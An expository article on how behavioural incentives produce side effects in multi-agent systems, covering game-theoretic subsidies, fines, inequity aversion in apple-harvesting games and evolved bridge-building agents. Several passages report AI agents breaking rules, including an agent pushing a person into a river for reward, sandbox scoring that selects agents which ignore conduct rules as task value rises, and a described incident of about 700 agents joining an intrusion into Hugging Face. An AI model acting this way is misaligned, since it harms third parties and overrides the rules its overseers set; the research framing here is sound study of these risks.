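# Unintended side effects of behavioural incentives in multi-agent systems and how to anticipate them

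## What is a behavioural incentive, and when does it have a side effect?

A behavioural incentive is a reward or penalty that someone adds to change what an agent does. Examples include a sales bonus, a parking fine, and the extra points a programmer gives a simulated robot for staying upright. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to the results, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in one environment. An incentive aimed at one of them tends to affect the others, because they draw on the same resources, copy each other, or get in each other's way.

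A side effect is any change, harmful or helpful, that an incentive causes other than the one its designer intended. The general problem is much older than computer simulation. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on why people who act with a clear purpose so often fail to foresee the results. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the sources of failure Merton named: ignorance and complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy of interests" (wanting one result so badly that you don't consider the others), basic values that demand an act regardless of its consequences, and predictions that change behaviour once they become public.

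Merton's list mostly concerns the planner's thinking. A more exact account of how agents choose helps explain what an incentive does to them.

### Policies, rewards and best responses

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. The agent takes an action, a transition function determines the new state of the environment (often with some randomness), and a reward function assigns a number to that state. The agent uses this number to improve its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In these terms, a behavioural incentive is a change to the reward function. It leaves the transition function unchanged, and the other agents also stay the same at least until they react.

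With other agents around, the best policy for any one of them depends on what the others are doing. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a best response as the policy that does best for an agent while everyone else's policy stays fixed. If every agent is playing a best response to all the others, the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the condition as

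$$J^{i}(\pi_i^{*}, \pi_{-i}^{*}) \ge J^{i}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{*}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s total reward, $\pi_i$ its own policy and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone else. No agent gains by changing only its own policy. Nothing in the definition requires the outcome to be good for anyone.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a reward

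The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the one-shot version, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024). Each payoff goes to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
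|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| Defect | T = 2 | P = 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 2 and cooperating pays 1. If the other player defects, defecting pays 0 and cooperating pays −1. Defection is the best reply either way, so two players who reason like this both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 each. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and mutual cooperation is the social optimum.

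Now suppose a central body gives every cooperator an extra θ. Cooperating then yields 1 + θ against a cooperator and −1 + θ against a defector, while defecting still yields 2 and 0. Cooperation is the better reply to either opponent when θ is above 1. A reward of 0.9 therefore changes nobody's best reply and costs nothing, since nobody collects it, while a reward of 1.1 turns two defectors into two cooperators. Whether the group is better off after funding the rewards is a separate calculation.

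The threshold is this simple only because, with these payoffs, defecting gains exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. The same reward therefore offsets the gain from defecting in both cases.

### Three kinds of simulated agent

Unlike the players above, most simulated agents don't work out their best reply. How they arrive at a policy affects how they respond to an incentive.

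Evolved agents get their policies by copying and random change. Han and colleagues model a population of 50 players, each with a fixed strategy. At every step the model picks one player, A, at random. Occasionally A switches to a random strategy (a mutation). Otherwise A looks at another random player, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (f_A - f_B)}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two players' payoffs and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. If B earns 1 more than A, the chance of copying is about 52% when β is 0.1 and about 73% when β is 1. Successful strategies spread, but noisily, and the clean threshold blurs. With β at 0.1, Han and colleagues report long-run cooperation of roughly 0.5 for an incentive worth 1.2 to its recipient, and roughly 0.8 for one worth 1.6. Players who always chose their best reply would have cooperated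 every time at both values.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, which it adjusts by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward usually comes from a function that a person wrote, and *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) observes that getting the behaviour you want then depends largely on writing the right function. Training several such agents in a shared environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

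In a game called Clean Up, agents earn reward for collecting apples. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows the regrowth of the apples, so an agent has to go and clean it, which by default earns nothing. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that agents took far longer to learn to clean without a reward for it, and so added a small one as an incentive. Adding reward to guide training is called reward shaping.

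Language-model agents are language models that act repeatedly in an environment through text or tools. van Duijn and colleagues describe one as a model plus a harness, meaning the ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of state. Much of the agent's policy comes from a model that a company trained earlier for other purposes. The harness may use the reward to retrain the model, pass it to the model as text, or do neither. The agent may therefore respond more to the description of an incentive than to the incentive itself.

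There is some evidence that a payoff table does not always predict what a language-model agent will do, even when the designer has written the table correctly. *Same Method, Different Task*, a 2026 paper on simulating societies with language models, describes an experiment that gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude a prompt about a shared stock they had to conserve together. But the program behind the prompt granted every request in full, the stock could not collapse, and an agent's solvency depended only on what it took for itself. The agents held back anyway, and in one condition the most restrained of them went insolvent. The paper calls this result suggestive and not a test, since the agents faced no real dilemma.

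### Side effects, and whose aim they miss

Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the designer intended. The Clean Up researchers added their reward so that agents would learn to clean sooner. If the agents had also stopped collecting apples and spent all their time cleaning the river, that would have been a side effect. So would an unexpectedly large harvest, unless the designer had added the reward to increase the harvest.

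The best-known account of incentives that miss their aim is *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an article that the management scholar Steven Kerr first published in 1975. The updated version (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company that hoped for good work from its claims staff. Outstanding employees got a 5% raise and almost everybody else got 4%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire raise. Excellent work was worth one percentage point and turning up was worth four or five, so the company got attendance instead. Even attendance was unreliable, because the rule counted absences rather than days. An employee who was already off sick for the second time could stay at home until the first absence was more than six months old.

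Kerr offers four explanations for reward systems like this: managers like simple, countable criteria; they reward what is easy to see; some privately want the behaviour they reward; and some put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. His evidence is a collection of cases chosen because they went wrong, so it doesn't show how often incentives fail.

The third explanation is a problem for any definition that depends on the designer's aim. If a manager rewards A and privately wants A, then A is not a side effect, even if the stated aim is B. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and can have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. The workable rule is to define side effects relative to the designer's stated aim, and to accept that this will sometimes include effects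 the designer was happy with. An effect can still be a side effect if the designer foresaw it and rewarded it anyway.

It is useful to separate five kinds.

- Effort leaves the tasks that earn nothing. Universities reward professors almost entirely for publications, Kerr writes, so professors concentrate on research at the expense of their students. (Economists have a theory of this, known as multitask incentive theory.)
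- An agent earns the reward without the intended act. Students who need grades more than knowledge buy term papers.
- The cost falls on a third party. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists assessing elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence.
- Other agents change their behaviour. Once good grades open doors, some parents sue over bad ones, and teachers who fear a lawsuit mark more generously.
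- The mix of agents in the population changes. College basketball players who pass instead of shooting have weaker scoring statistics and are less likely to reach the professional leagues, which fill up with shooters even if no player ever changes his game.

Of the 598 incapacity proceedings that Broward County started and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr clearly thinks the fees explain this. They may, but people don't usually end up in such a hearing without some reason, and he gives no figure from a county that paid the same for either finding.

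Simulated agents harm third parties just as readily, and the cause is clearer. In a toy environment from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. The agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, because its reward function accounts for the ice cream but not the person. A penalty of 11 for pushing people would stop this. The paper calls the version with the penalty an "oracle", which is a fair name because the designer has to foresee that the agent might push someone into the river.

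The last two kinds on the list are easy to confuse. If cooperation in a group rises from 20% to 60% after a reward is introduced, defectors may have started cooperating, or they may have left and cooperators taken their places. An observer who only counts cooperative acts can't tell which. The difference matters when the reward stops, because people who changed their behaviour can change it back the same day, while a group that has lost its defectors may go on cooperating for some time.

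### Environmental and social pressure

An incentive is never the only pressure on an agent. Environmental pressure comes from the physical or task setting, such as how scarce the apples are, how fast they regrow, and how far away the river is. Social pressure comes from what other agents do. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents, separating scarce resources and blocked paths from inducements that arise in dealings with a user.

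Social pressure can change how much energy people use. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Human Social Factors in Climate Change Mitigation* (2020) recounts that when households learn the average consumption, heavy users can cut back and light users can start using more. The households were responding to what other people did, not to payments or fines, so this was not an incentive in the strict sense.

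An agent can be under social pressure without knowing that other agents exist. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis study simulated agents that pursue their own goals in a shared world and cannot learn that the others exist. They call any effect one agent has on another's ability to reach its goal "interference", whether it helps or hinders, and stress that it can travel through the environment. They write that physical and social surroundings shape what agents learn, "whether they are aware of it or not".

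This makes the two pressures hard for the agent to tell apart. A Clean Up agent that finds few apples could be facing slow regrowth, neighbours who got there first, or a river that nobody has cleaned. The orchard looks the same in all three cases. A practical test is to ask what would remain if the agent were alone, since the regrowth rate would but the neighbours' harvesting would not. A designer who mistakes a social pressure for an environmental one may well reward the wrong behaviour, such as searching harder for apples when the problem is that nobody cleans the river.

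### Why the incentive alone doesn't settle the effect

The effect of an incentive therefore depends on the environment as well as on the incentive's terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a reward of 1.5 for cooperating makes cooperation the best reply whatever the other player does, so both players cooperate. Suppose the temptation T rises from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0.5 and defecting yields 0, so cooperating is still better. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2.5 and defecting yields 3, so defecting is now better. With the same reward, each player's best reply is now the opposite of what the other does, and if both settle on a definite choice, the stable outcome is one cooperator and one defector.

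An incentive's effect depends on the agents as much as on the payoffs. In the original game, a reward of 1.2 produces the rewarded behaviour in every best-replying player but in only about half of Han and colleagues' imitators. A language-model agent might ignore the reward and follow the story in its prompt instead.

Even the number of agents can matter. In August 2026 City St George's, a London university, described a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of groups of language-model agents that had to coordinate on a choice. The groups could settle on something other than what their members individually preferred, and their behaviour could change qualitatively as the group grew. The study is only indirectly relevant to incentives, because it used a deliberately simple setting and measured what groups converged on, not how they responded to a reward. But if group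 size alone can change behaviour in this way, a designer who tests a reward on five agents learns rather little about how fifty would respond to it.

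## Why does the same incentive help in one environment and fail in another?

A reward that had worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma failed when the temptation payoff rose from 2 to 3. The reason is easy to see with only four payoffs, but harder to see when agents' actions change the environment, because an incentive that starts at the right size can become the wrong size later.

### A subsidy that works

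In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) simulates an incentive that works. An agent moves along a line towards a goal and cares only about arriving quickly. It has three actions: a fast one that pollutes heavily, a slow one that pollutes moderately, and a detour that lowers the agent's reward but removes some of the accumulated pollution. A second party, the principal (the economists' word for whoever pays an agent to act on their behalf), loses reward at every step depending on the pollution level, and loses more at the end.

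The agent uses Q-learning, keeping a table that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Without a subsidy, it learns to choose the fast action almost every time, and pollution accumulates. Helou then adds a fixed subsidy from the principal for each detour, set to offset the reward the agent loses by taking it. The agent starts taking detours early in each run, pollution at the finish falls, and the combined reward of agent and principal rises. Helou plots these gains as curves but doesn't give numbers for their size.

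This environment suits a subsidy because the rewarded action removes pollution directly, the principal knows what that action costs the agent, and there is only one learner, so no other agent can react. Each of these conditions could easily fail elsewhere.

Take the cost. In the theoretical part of the paper, the smallest payment that gets the agent to choose action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\tau^{*}_{s}(a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

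where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts in its own best interest afterwards. The payment has to cover the gap between the action the principal wants and the agent's favourite. That gap depends on the state. Suppose a detour costs the agent 1 at the start of the line and 3 near the goal. A flat subsidy of 2 then overpays at the start and buys nothing near the goal. The overpayment would not even show up in Helou's results, because his measure of welfare adds the two parties' rewards together and the payments between them cancel.

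A principal who doesn't know the gap can search for it. In Helou's method, the principal offers one payment for a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes the desired action, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of uncertainty each time. He proves that this eventually brings welfare close to the best possible, assuming that the agent learns reasonably well, every state keeps recurring, and the environment's rules stay fixed. If what the agent loses by taking a detour changed after the search, the principal would still be offering a payment based on the old loss.

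### Envy and guilt in two apple games

An older experiment from DeepMind isolates the effect of the environment well, because it puts the same incentives into two different games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised learning agents for inequality. The penalties come from a model of fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, in which player $i$'s utility is

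$$U_i = r_i - \alpha E_i - \beta G_i$$

$$E_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\; r_j - r_i) \qquad G_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\; r_i - r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is what player $i$ earned and $N$ is the number of players. $E_i$ is how far the others are ahead of player $i$, averaged over all of them, and $G_i$ is how far they are behind, averaged the same way. The α term penalises earning less than others, which is loosely envy, and the β term penalises earning more, which is loosely guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one of five players has earned 14 and the other four have earned 10 each. An envious player on 10 loses (5/4) × 4 = 5, which is half its earnings. A guilty player on 14 loses (0.05/4) × 16 = 0.2.

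The formula assumes that all agents receive rewards at the same moment. In a long game they don't, so the comparison uses a running total for each agent that grows with each new reward and fades with time. Every agent can see every total.

Cleanup and Harvest both have five players, who get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Any player can fine another, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. Cleanup is the river game described earlier, but in this version the river starts so dirty that no apples grow until someone cleans it. Harvest has no river, and its apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch that players have picked bare never recovers. On each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if there are two and 0.5% if there is one.

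Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a high total reward, with two of the agents reliably cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. A designer who had tested only on Cleanup would have kept guilt and discarded envy, the incentive that worked better in Harvest.

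Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what players must do in each game. In Cleanup, somebody has to do an unpaid job. An agent that is ahead of its neighbours can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others to eat. An envious agent mostly learns to fine whoever is ahead, and a fine for harvesting doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, players have to hold back, and fines work well because they punish an agent while it is stripping a patch. Guilt is a poor guide in Harvest because who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, and that changes quickly.

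An incentive with the right size and target can still fail if it comes late. The harm from overharvesting or neglecting the river arrives long after the act, and learning agents are bad at connecting the two. The inequality penalties arrive almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup and envy stopped producing effective policing in Harvest.

They add a rough calculation for a large group. Say that in the short run a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns $c$, with $d$ greater than $c$, and that $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate. A guilty defector's payoff is then

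$$d - \beta(d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

If nobody cooperates, everyone earns the same and guilt has no effect, so guilt can sustain cooperation but can't start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup first learn behaviour that produces several cooperators, so guilt can take effect, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect.

The defector's payoff drops below the cooperator's only if β*x*/*N* is above 1, which requires β to be above 1, but the value that worked best in training was 0.05. The fading reward totals probably account for the difference, because each apple keeps counting in the comparison for many steps. The calculation is therefore more useful for explaining why guilt deters defection only when enough other agents cooperate than for predicting how much guilt is needed.

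The envy and guilt penalties both had side effects. Envy made Harvest sustainable, but agents lost a huge amount of reward to fines, each of which destroys 51 apples' worth of reward and gives nobody anything. Envy therefore looks more successful when measured by apples eaten than by reward. In a separate two-player test, envious agents also pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, although they got none of them. Guilty agents wasted less but were easy to exploit, and guilt worked in Cleanup only when guilty agents were a large part of the group.

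### Fining early and fining late

Harvest's agents could fine each other at any time, whether the orchard was full or nearly bare. In *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, Cao, Hua and Liu (2026) ask whether the timing of the fines matters.

Their model is an evolutionary one, with an infinitely large population whose members meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $x$ be the share who cooperate, and let $n$ describe a shared resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). Both change over time:

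$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,f(x,n)$$

$$\dot{n} = \varepsilon\, n(1-n)\,[(1+\theta)x - 1]$$

The dot means rate of change. The function $f$ is how much more a cooperator earns than a defector, so cooperation spreads whenever $f$ is positive. In the second equation, ε sets how fast the resource responds, and θ is the ratio of what a cooperator restores to what a defector destroys. The resource grows only while the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ).

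In one of Cao and colleagues' payoff sets, defecting against a cooperator gains 1.5 whatever the state of the resource. Defecting against a defector gains 1 when the resource is abundant and 0.5 when it is exhausted. θ is 0.2, so the resource recovers only if more than 83% cooperate. Without a fine, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so everyone ends up defecting and the resource disappears.

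Now add a fine $r$ for defecting. Cao and colleagues compare two schedules. The early fine applies when the resource is abundant, so its expected size is $nr$. The late fine applies when the resource is scarce, and its expected size is $(1-n)r$. With the payoffs above, the early fine gives

$$f(x,n) = nr - (1-n)(0.5 + x) - n(1 + 0.5x)$$

and the late fine replaces $nr$ with $(1-n)r$. The stability conditions that Cao and colleagues derive then lead to these long-run outcomes:

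| Fine | Early (resource abundant) | Late (resource scarce) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Everyone defects, resource gone | Everyone defects, resource gone |
| 1 | Everyone defects, resource gone | Half cooperate, resource gone |
| 2 | Full cooperation with an abundant resource, or total collapse | 83% cooperate, resource at 0.32 |

With an early fine of 2, the system has two stable outcomes. When the resource is abundant, the fine is larger than anything a defector could gain, so full cooperation sustains itself. When the resource is nearly gone, the fine has shrunk almost to nothing, so defection sustains itself. The starting point determines which outcome the system reaches. For example, it reaches full cooperation if it starts with 90% cooperators and a resource level of 0.9, but collapses if it starts with 50% cooperators and a level of 0.5. In their own example of this case, Cao and colleagues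 find that only a fairly small set of starting points leads to full cooperation.

With a late fine of 2, collapse is no longer stable, because defectors face a large fine once the resource runs low. Cooperation recovers and the resource starts to grow. As it grows, the fine shrinks and defecting becomes attractive again. These effects balance when 83% cooperate and the resource is about a third full. Raising the late fine to 5 would lift the resource level to 0.72 but leave the share of cooperators unchanged, because 83% is the only share at which the resource neither grows nor shrinks. Full cooperation can't last under this schedule, because it fills the resource, and there is then no fine to deter defection.

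Cao and colleagues conclude that enforcement should come early, while conditions are good. That seems only half right for this set of payoffs. The best outcome under an early fine is better than under a late one, but the worst outcome is also worse. Starting from 50% cooperators and a half-full resource, an early fine of 2 ends in collapse, while a late fine of 2 ends with 83% cooperating. A fine of 1 has no effect if it comes early. If it comes late, it keeps half the population cooperating, but the resource is gone either way.

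A fine of 2 that applied in every state would always outweigh the gain from defecting, which is never more than 1.5, and would lead to full cooperation from any start with at least some cooperators. The choice between fining early and fining late matters when an enforcer lacks the resources to do both. The model can't show when that is, because fining uses none of the enforcer's resources in it. Fines also take effect immediately in the model, and Cao and colleagues list delays as a topic for future work.

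Strengthening an incentive that works can also destabilise the system. If the payoffs in abundance are changed so that defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector, and everything else stays the same, a late fine between about 1.33 and 3.5 leads to a steady mix of cooperation and resource. Above 3.5, the population swings between near-universal defection and near-universal cooperation, the resource swings between empty and full, and each swing comes closer to the extremes than the one before. Cao and colleagues simulate this with a fine of 4. Someone who saw a fine of 2 working well and doubled it to be safe would therefore cause these swings.

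### When every copy has the same luck

In problems like the fishing ground that Cao and colleagues study, agents change their environment, and those changes affect which actions earn rewards. An incentive can also have different effects in two environments that don't change in response to what the agents do.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider a population of copies of one AI agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant asked for a document can send it or withhold it. Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. Each copy that chose the rewarded action produces $m$ copies in the next generation, and the rest produce none. All the copies face the same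 state, so the same action is rewarded for every copy in a given generation.

Let $f$ be the share of copies that take the task action. The lineage's size is multiplied by $mf$ in a generation that rewards the task and by $m(1-f)$ in a generation that rewards conduct. Because sizes multiply from one generation to the next, long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithm:

$$\ln m + 0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f)$$

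Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), so growth is highest at *f* = 0.8. The best division of copies matches the frequency of the rewards. If $m$ is 2, a lineage with 80% of its copies on the task grows by about 21% a generation in the long run. A lineage that splits evenly stays about the same size, and one with 99% on the task shrinks by about 21% a generation.

Following the 80/20 mixture lowers a single copy's chance of success. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, while one that follows the mixture succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if every copy always does the task, the whole lineage disappears in the first generation that rewards conduct. With the mixture, some copies fail in every generation, but others succeed and keep the lineage going.

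In a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, every generation rewards the task action. Long-run growth is ln *m* + ln *f*, which rises with *f* all the way to *f* = 1. Selection in the sandbox therefore favours lineages that never observe the rule. If one of these lineages then enters the 80/20 environment, it grows until the first conduct generation, which takes five generations on average to arrive, and leaves no copies after it. About a third of such lineages would last longer than five generations, long enough to look like a success.

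The sandbox scores would not have revealed this risk, since the lineage that dies out grew fastest in the sandbox. The task reward favoured exactly what it was given for, so it did not go wrong in any ordinary sense.

How much of this carries over to real systems depends on several strong assumptions. Brennan and colleagues assume that the rewarded state is the same for every copy, that reproduction is all or nothing, that states are independent from one generation to the next, and that the population is so large that exactly a share $f$ takes the task action. The first assumption matters most. If each copy faced its own independent state, the lineage would grow by a factor of $m[0.8f + 0.2(1 - f)]$ every generation, and always doing the task would be best. If the state were common half the time, the best share would be 0.88. The same 80% reward frequency can therefore favour 80%, 88% or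 100% task completion, depending on how often the copies face the same state.

The answer also changes if copies that refuse a rewarded task still leave some offspring instead of none. Following the rule every time can then be best, even though people occasionally reward breaking it. In a finite population, a lineage can lose all its copies in one bad generation even if it divides them between the two actions.

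A hard prohibition also works in some environments and fails in others. Brennan and colleagues compare an agent that can never take the task action in a given situation with one that starts undecided and learns, each running as 100 copies that meet the situation 139 times. If people never reward the task there and one violation shuts down the whole deployment, the restricted agent's deployment always survives and the learner's almost never does. If people reward the task 5% of the time and the deployment shuts down whenever no copy takes a rewarded action, the learner's deployment survives with probability 0.92 and the restricted agent's with probability 0.001. Which design is safer depends on the environment's rewards and shutdown conditions, which the designer may not know.

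### When the stakes rise

Only the frequency of rewards matters in the selection model. Many agents also respond to the size of rewards, which gives an incentive another way to fail outside the setting it was tuned for.

Brennan and colleagues study a policy that weighs the value of the task, $u_T$, against the importance of the rule, $u_C$, using two fixed weights. It takes the task action with probability

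$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}$$

In a constructed environment of 144 situations, people never reward the task if the rule's importance is 2 or more. Below that level, they trade one off against the other. The weights that do best overall are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. People never want a rule of importance 2.5 broken, but a policy with these weights breaks it about 0.5% of the time when the task is worth 1, about 29% when it is worth 3, and more than 99% when it is worth 6. The policy is more likely to break the rule than keep it once the task is worth more than 3.4.

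The agent would appear obedient in tests with low-value tasks. But it uses the same pair of weights in every situation, including those where the task's value should not affect its choice. Ignoring the task's value everywhere would prevent high-value tasks from making the agent disobey, but it would then take the task action at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to. Brennan and colleagues limit this result to policies with fixed linear weights. A single reward score can represent more flexible trade-offs if the designer allows them.

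Their alternative is a policy that counts. In each situation it takes the task action with probability

$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where $n$ is now the number of times the situation has come up, $k$ is how many of those times the environment rewarded the task, and α and β (no relation to envy and guilt) represent its initial leaning. Raising the value of the task has no effect on this policy. Changing what the environment rewards does.

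Suppose the agent starts with α and β both equal to 1 and has met a situation 100 times among people who always rewarded following the rule. It now breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it is then trained in a sandbox that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule half the time after 100 sandbox exposures. Its first violation will probably come much sooner, within about 12 exposures, because the small chances add up and keep growing. With 1,000 exposures to people beforehand, the agent takes ten times as many sandbox exposures (1,000) to reach the point where it breaks the rule half the time, but its first violation will probably come within about 37, only about three times as many as before.

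A learner that forgets is far more fragile. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation, seven sandbox exposures are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long people trained it before. But forgetting can help when an environment's rewards keep changing, because a learner that gives more weight to recent experience can adapt faster than one that weights all experience equally.

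Brennan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small neural networks, which they trained in the 144-situation environment and then moved to the sandbox. They measured how often the networks broke rules that people had never wanted broken. A network that predicted which action the environment would reward, and kept rehearsing its whole history, broke them 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox exposures per situation. The same kind of network without rehearsal, offered the same reward in the sandbox, broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 exposures per situation.

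The learning objective also mattered. Networks that learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action the environment rewarded more often. This is sensible for a single agent, but in the selection model a lineage with this kind of policy eventually dies out.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes how deployed language models behave. They open with an incident from the summer of 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. They regard it as an example of conflict between task completion and conduct, but don't claim that the kind of selection they model caused it. Real agents may also be able to tamper with the scorer, ask for clarification or defer to a person, which the agents in their model can't do. It remains unknown whether language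 models match the frequency of rewards, or keep what people taught them through later training. To find out, they propose training an open-weight language model among human evaluators and in a sandbox, in both orders, and varying the value of the task separately from the importance of the rule.

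## How do other agents change what an incentive rewards?

One agent's actions can change which action earns another agent the most reward, so an incentive's effect can change even when the reward rule and the layout of the environment stay the same. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes and colleagues isolate this effect using the River Crossing Dilemma, a simulated world with only two agents.

### Two agents and a river

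The world is a grid of 19 by 19 cells with a river two cells wide down the middle. The two agents start in opposite corners. Each has two resources to collect, one on each side of the river, and neither can pick up the other's. An agent that steps into the water drowns, so it needs a bridge to cross. An agent builds a bridge by carrying stones to the river and dropping two in the same place. Either agent can then use the bridge, whoever built it.

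An agent's fitness, the score that decides whether evolution copies it, is

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{2} - 0.1\,\frac{s_i(1+s_i)}{2} - f_i$$

where $r_i$ is the number of its own resources that agent $i$ has collected, $s_i$ is the number of stones it has placed, and $f_i$ is 1 if it drowned and 0 otherwise. The first stone costs 0.1 and the second costs another 0.2. Nothing in the formula refers to the other agent.

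The agents can't perceive each other either. A small neural network with six inputs controls each agent. The inputs are whether the agent is on grass, a resource, water or a stone, whether it is carrying a stone, and whether there is a half-built bridge anywhere in the river. The last input is the same whichever agent placed the stone.

Each agent comes from its own population of 25. In every generation, the program tests three members and replaces the worst with the offspring of the other two. Agents don't learn during their lives, so all improvement comes from selection and mutation.

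### One fitness function, three best behaviours

Barnes and colleagues publish these payoffs for an agent, depending on how many stones each side places:

| | Other places 0 | Other places 1 | Other places 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent places 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent places 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the other agent places no stones, an agent does best by placing two, which scores 0.7. If the other agent places one, it does best by adding one, which scores 0.9. If the other agent builds the whole bridge, it does best by doing nothing, which scores 1.0. The same fitness function therefore rewards building a bridge, sharing the work or leaving it to someone else, depending on what the other agent does.

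This is a version of the Snowdrift Game, in which two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. It has three Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises its choice: each agent places one stone, or either agent places two while the other places none. Even a designer who knows the fitness function perfectly can't tell from it which of these will evolve.

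The payoff table leaves out a common outcome, in which an agent never crosses the river but collects the resource on its own bank, worth 0.5. Including this outcome changes the two zeros in the top row to 0.5 and the −0.1 to 0.4. The best choices stay the same but become harder to find. An agent on its own scores 0.5 with no stones, 0.4 with one and 0.7 with two, so evolution has to get past a worse score to reach a better one. An agent whose partner reliably places one stone doesn't have this problem, because its own first stone raises its score from 0.5 to 0.9.

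### When capable agents share a world

Barnes and colleagues took ten agents that had evolved alone for 500,000 generations and could all build a bridge and collect both resources. They paired the agents and stopped evolution, so no agent's policy could change. Agent B scored higher than before when paired with Agent H, because it could use H's bridge. It often failed with Agent G and could not reach its goal with Agent F. All three partners did about as well as they had alone.

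B's policy was identical in all three cases. A likely reason for its failures is that it had evolved in a world where a half-built bridge always meant B itself had placed a stone. In a shared world, the same input can come from another agent's stone, and evolution had never tested B's response to that.

The researchers then arranged the ten agents in 30 pairs and let them evolve for another 1.5 million generations. In every pair, at least one agent lost the ability to reach the goal alone. Most often, one agent kept building and the other came to rely on its bridge. Barnes and colleagues call this exploitation, although neither agent can detect the other. The exploiting agents gradually lost the ability to use stones, presumably because mutations that damaged this ability no longer put them at a disadvantage.

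As a side effect, the fitness function gives a higher score to an agent that depends on another agent's work. The agent that builds the bridge gets 0.7, and the agent that uses it gets 1.0. Anyone choosing between them by fitness would pick the one that fails when left alone, because the scores don't show this dependence.

Some pairs never settled into a steady arrangement. At one stage, Agent B's best score with Agent F kept switching between 0.9 and 0.4. B was placing one stone and relying on F for the second, and F didn't always place it.

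### Measuring volatility

Barnes and colleagues call this instability volatility. They measure it by the standard deviation over time of the best agent's score in a population, the total size of the score's changes, and the number of changes. In 100 runs from random starting points, the best score changed about 5 times on average when an agent evolved alone and 150 times when it shared the world. But the shared runs lasted three times as long, which gave the score more chances to change.

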